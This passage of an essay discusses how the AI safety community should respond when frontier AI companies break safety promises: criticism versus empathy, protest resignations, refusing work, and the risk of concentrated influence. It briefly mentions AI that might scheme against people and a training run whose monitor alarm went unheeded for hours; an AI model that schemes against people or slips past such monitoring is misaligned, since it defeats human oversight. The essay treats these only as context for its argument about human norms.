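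Silence also gives companies less reason to keep their promises. If a company saves $50 million by breaking a promise, and exposure would cost it $200 million in lost staff and customers, breaking the promise pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. Raising the share of such breaches that the community exposes from 10% to 40% would therefore deter this one.

A safety promise can lapse gradually, as happened at OpenAI. In 2023 the company pledged 20% of its computing power to a team that would work on controlling superintelligence. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended that October, and in February 2026 the company disbanded another successor, the Mission Alignment team, after 16 months. A charitable observer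 could have accepted each change as an ordinary reorganisation, so people would notice the pattern only if someone remembered the original pledge and was willing to bring it up.

Ngo wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about what went wrong, and to consider who is willing to have those conversations when deciding whom to work for, fund and associate with. He doesn't want a tribunal, because he thinks the field has no institution reliable enough to run one.

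### The case for empathy

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Andrew Critch (2023) argued that people were already criticising OpenAI too much. He thought OpenAI was an easy target because it had released its products, published its plans and testified to Congress, and that attacking it for what it had revealed would teach other companies to reveal less. He also thought OpenAI had behaved much as it had said it would.

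Critch also worried about what hostility does to the people it targets. He had once thought the views of Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, were thoughtful and reasonable. Between roughly 2015 and 2020, he recalled, many safety advocates were very rude to LeCun. By 2023, Critch thought LeCun's public statements about AI risk had become much worse, and he held many of LeCun's opponents responsible. He regretted not objecting sooner and feared that the public would treat Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis the same way.

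Critch favored empathy even though he put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at about 20%, and he had signed the open letter calling for a pause. He also wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from training large AI models, because he thought it had released its products recklessly. His empathy is therefore compatible with very heavy penalties, and mainly rules out contempt and attacks on whichever company is easiest to attack.

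Evidence could help show how much criticism is useful. Critch's view would gain support if companies that were attacked went on to publish less about their risks than similar companies that weren't attacked. The LeCun example is weak evidence, because Meta had commercial reasons to play down the danger and nobody knows what LeCun would have told politer critics. The case for criticism would gain support if companies corrected themselves after public complaints, as Anthropic did when it offered within days to rewrite part of its bill.

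One reason Critch gave for trusting OpenAI was that its charter put it under "tremendous pressure" from its staff and the public to behave well. OpenAI has since dropped the charter's promise to help a careful rival, which weakens that reason. A charter creates pressure only if people complain when the company departs from it, so even Critch's case for trusting OpenAI depended on people being willing to criticise the company.

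### Leaving in protest

Employees have the hardest decision about whether to cooperate, because a company can ignore outside critics more easily than it can do without its researchers. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly. His announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have owned any of its shares, though he still had a stake in OpenAI.

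Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on.

His resignation led others to speak out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Sam Marks also confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

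Coxon's resignation prompted Joe Benton to explain why he had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they fear that less conscientious people will take their company's place if it stops, and that they may take part in enormous harm if it continues. Benton was about to join METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. He doubted that politicians would restrain AI companies while nobody outside could see what the companies were doing, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

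Employees can also speak out together without resigning. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon's resignation seems to have added a personal story the public could follow, and it prompted senior staff to state their fears in their own names.

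David Robinson left OpenAI less than a month after Coxon's announcement. He had spent three and a half years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his essay for The Atlantic, in which he wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which were growing along with the systems' abilities. OpenAI replied that it was still improving its safety measures.

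新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, gives more of Robinson's reasons. During one training run, monitors raised an alarm, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. Robinson said that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or stopping reactors from melting down. He wanted AI companies to borrow from those industries and use several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

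### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an essay addressed to researchers he had trained or influenced. He admitted that he had spent years believing whatever let him continue the work he loved. He did not condemn people who stayed, and accepted that they had far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with shipping the next model.

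Bengio also complained that the companies' leaders said they had a choice but didn't act on it. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us." Yet each company said it had to keep going because a rival or China would otherwise build such AI first. Bengio rejected this argument because no company was ready to build it safely, and neither was the United States or China. Coxon had described a similar fatalism among the staff, who accepted the race and tried only to make their own part of it safer.

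Bengio invited researchers to join efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that won't scheme against people. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, so he had an interest in persuading researchers to join, though he was open about it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he criticises, also expected to build AI more carefully than anyone else. LawZero has no shareholders, but OpenAI had none when it began, so a researcher might ask what would stop LawZero from changing as OpenAI did.

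### The case for staying

The simplest argument for staying is that companies would replace worried employees with people who aren't worried. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100 of them fear a catastrophe. If 50 of those leave and the company replaces them, it loses half of its internal critics but slows down very little. Some safety research also requires access to the largest models, because the most worrying behaviour often doesn't appear in small ones.

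The strength of this argument depends on how much influence those critics have. Leaving would sacrifice something real if they can point to launches they delayed or safeguards they won. But if managers listen politely and change nothing, the company benefits from the critics' good reputation without conceding anything.

A forum post in September 2026 urged employees to stay in their jobs but openly refuse harmful work, and see whether the company fired them. It predicted that "fired for refusing to speed up AI" would make a bigger headline than a resignation, and that colleagues and investors would lose trust in managers who fired a respected person for taking a moral stand. The company would probably negotiate instead, and it couldn't give the job to someone more compliant while the employee still held it. If the whole company was doing harm and no particular task stood out, the post suggested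 refusing all work until, for example, training runs stopped.

Several readers doubted that managers would respond this way. A rich company could give the employee an unimportant job and wait for a mistake that would justify dismissal. An employee who refuses all work immediately gives the company an ordinary reason to dismiss them. Other readers pointed out that outsiders can easily verify a resignation but can't tell whether an employee who stays is refusing anything.

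OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn supports the doubters. The company said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, objected that the kind of information mattered a great deal. Without knowing that, the public couldn't judge whether the company had enforced a reasonable rule or got rid of critics. An employee who wants to make a moral point may do better to resign at a time of their choosing than to wait until the company dismisses them.

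Refusing particular tasks can still work. One researcher said they joined OpenAI determined to do nothing harmful, including work on capabilities, and thought a relaxed manager and an established reputation had helped. Another reader suggested secretly slowing down bad projects. Secrecy would lose most of the value of refusing, because colleagues and the public would learn nothing, and it would give companies good reason to distrust every employee who worried about safety.

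Some worried employees can leave while others stay. Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss because Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed it, and Hubinger might not have spoken so plainly if Coxon had stayed. But people who stay help the public only if they are free to say what they believe. They should also decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell somebody who will remind them.

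### Who gets the credit

Resigning brings attention, which creates an awkward incentive to join a company before objecting to it. Journalists wanted to hear from Coxon because he had worked at two frontier companies. A researcher who turned down both has no resignation to announce. Former employees also find it easier to raise money for new organisations, since funders are impressed by where they worked.

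Many people noticed that those who leave may already be rich. 爱范儿 reports that online critics of Robinson wanted anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold. A reader of the September forum post wondered whether people should now join a company, do as they were told until they had some credibility, and then begin to refuse. If many young researchers decided to do this, a norm meant to restrain the companies would help them recruit. Fewer people will also decline to join if those who decline get nothing for it.

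One reply is that sacrifice makes a warning more believable. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him a lot of money. People took him more seriously as a result. Losing his shares made Coxon more credible too. But this reply explains only why the public should listen to people who had something to give up.

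Funders and employers can do more to encourage refusal. An organisation like METR could count a declined offer from a frontier company in an applicant's favour, and a foundation could do the same when it awards grants. They could check such claims fairly easily, because companies put job offers in writing. They can also create well-paid posts outside the frontier companies, so that researchers give up less by leaving or never joining. LawZero's new funding may therefore do as much for the norm of refusal as Bengio's appeal to conscience. A few people will refuse whatever they have to give up, but a norm that depends on them will probably not last.

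### Influence that a movement can't defend

A movement may sometimes need to turn down power as well as jobs. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, argues in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* that good people often do harm by building something powerful and then losing control of it. In one of his stories, neighbouring peoples join a wise king's kingdom. Each new province helps the kingdom resist invaders but not traitors, and a noble eventually poisons the king and takes over the whole kingdom.

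Habryka thinks AI safety may have made this mistake. He estimates that frontier companies employ more than half of the field's talent. If so, the field's overall view of how hard alignment is may depend on what those companies need to believe. He suspects it might have been better for many existing fields to study AI in their own ways, even if less well, because no company could have influenced them all at once.

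Suppose a single large organisation has a 5% chance each year of being taken over by people with other aims. Over ten years, that adds up to a chance of about 40%. If ten small organisations each face the same risk independently, an average of about four will be taken over in that time, but the chance of losing all ten is only about one in 10,000. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but with ten organisations, at least one will almost certainly still be able to object.

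The weak point is the word "independently". One reader replied that powerful people usually find divided groups easier to control because they can set them against each other, as Spanish conquerors did in the Americas and the Persian empire did to the Greeks. Habryka agreed that a loose movement isn't safe. He thinks AI safety has plenty of resources to capture and few defences, because it has no formal membership and follows whoever has the most prestige at the time. He would feel better if it had something like courts. He also accepts that some problems require concentrated power, and asks only that people who concentrate it have a realistic plan for keeping it out of the wrong hands, beyond saying that the people in charge will be good and honest.

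A reply to Ngo's history of the field takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that safety researchers failed by ignoring money and politics and would fail again if they now turned inwards to repair their norms. Governments may soon act, it says, and will need proposals they can enforce. It adds that even a regulator partly captured by industry has more effect on the world than a good blog post. The reply proposes dividing the field into intellectual, political and financial arms. Researchers would keep strict standards, while the other two arms would promote their conclusions to legislators, insurers and investors, with help from people who have regulated nuclear power and biotechnology.

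This fits Robinson's complaint that AI companies lack such experience, and safety advocates who avoid power can't pass laws. But the proposal depends on the researchers keeping authority over colleagues who have the money and political contacts, and it doesn't explain how they would. Legal authority alone did not protect OpenAI's directors in 2023. Advocates who work with powerful people need protections that still hold after a quarrel, such as money from several unrelated sources and a right to publish without permission.

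### A test for refusing

Someone who believes a task is seriously wrong can refuse it even if no one has broken a promise. Coxon's resignation was partly this kind of refusal. Withdrawing cooperation to change a company's behaviour is different, because it can punish the wrong people or start a feud. Four questions help determine when it is justified.

- What exactly did the company promise? The wording matters, because many people remembered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as firmer than it was.
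- Can other people see the breach? If they can't, a refusal looks like spite, and the first step should be to publish the evidence or demand it.
- Would refusing change what the company has reason to do? One researcher who turns down a job may change nothing, but fifty who say publicly that they will do so for the same reason might.
- Is it clear how the company can restore cooperation? A company that expects the same hostility whatever it does has no reason to improve.

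Two cases involving OpenAI can be used to test this: its 2023 pledge of computing power and an August 2026 dispute over its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had divided the team's work among other groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI denied disbanding the team.

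| Question | The pledge of computing power | The preparedness team |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI promise? | 20% of its computing power for one team's work | To keep assessing catastrophic risks, which different groups could do |
| Can others see a breach? | Partly, since the team's end was public | Not yet, since the company disputes the report |
| Would refusing change its incentives? | Yes, if enough safety researchers turned down jobs | Probably not while the facts are unclear |
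| What would restore cooperation? | A new pledge, with an auditor to check it | Letting outside evaluators see who does the assessments and with what resources |

OpenAI's handling of its computing power pledge justifies public criticism. If the company won't say what happened to the computing power, it also justifies a coordinated refusal to work there. The dispute over the preparedness team justifies asking questions, but it would be too early to refuse to cooperate over it. If OpenAI let evaluators in and they found the assessments sound, its critics should say so as publicly as they had complained.
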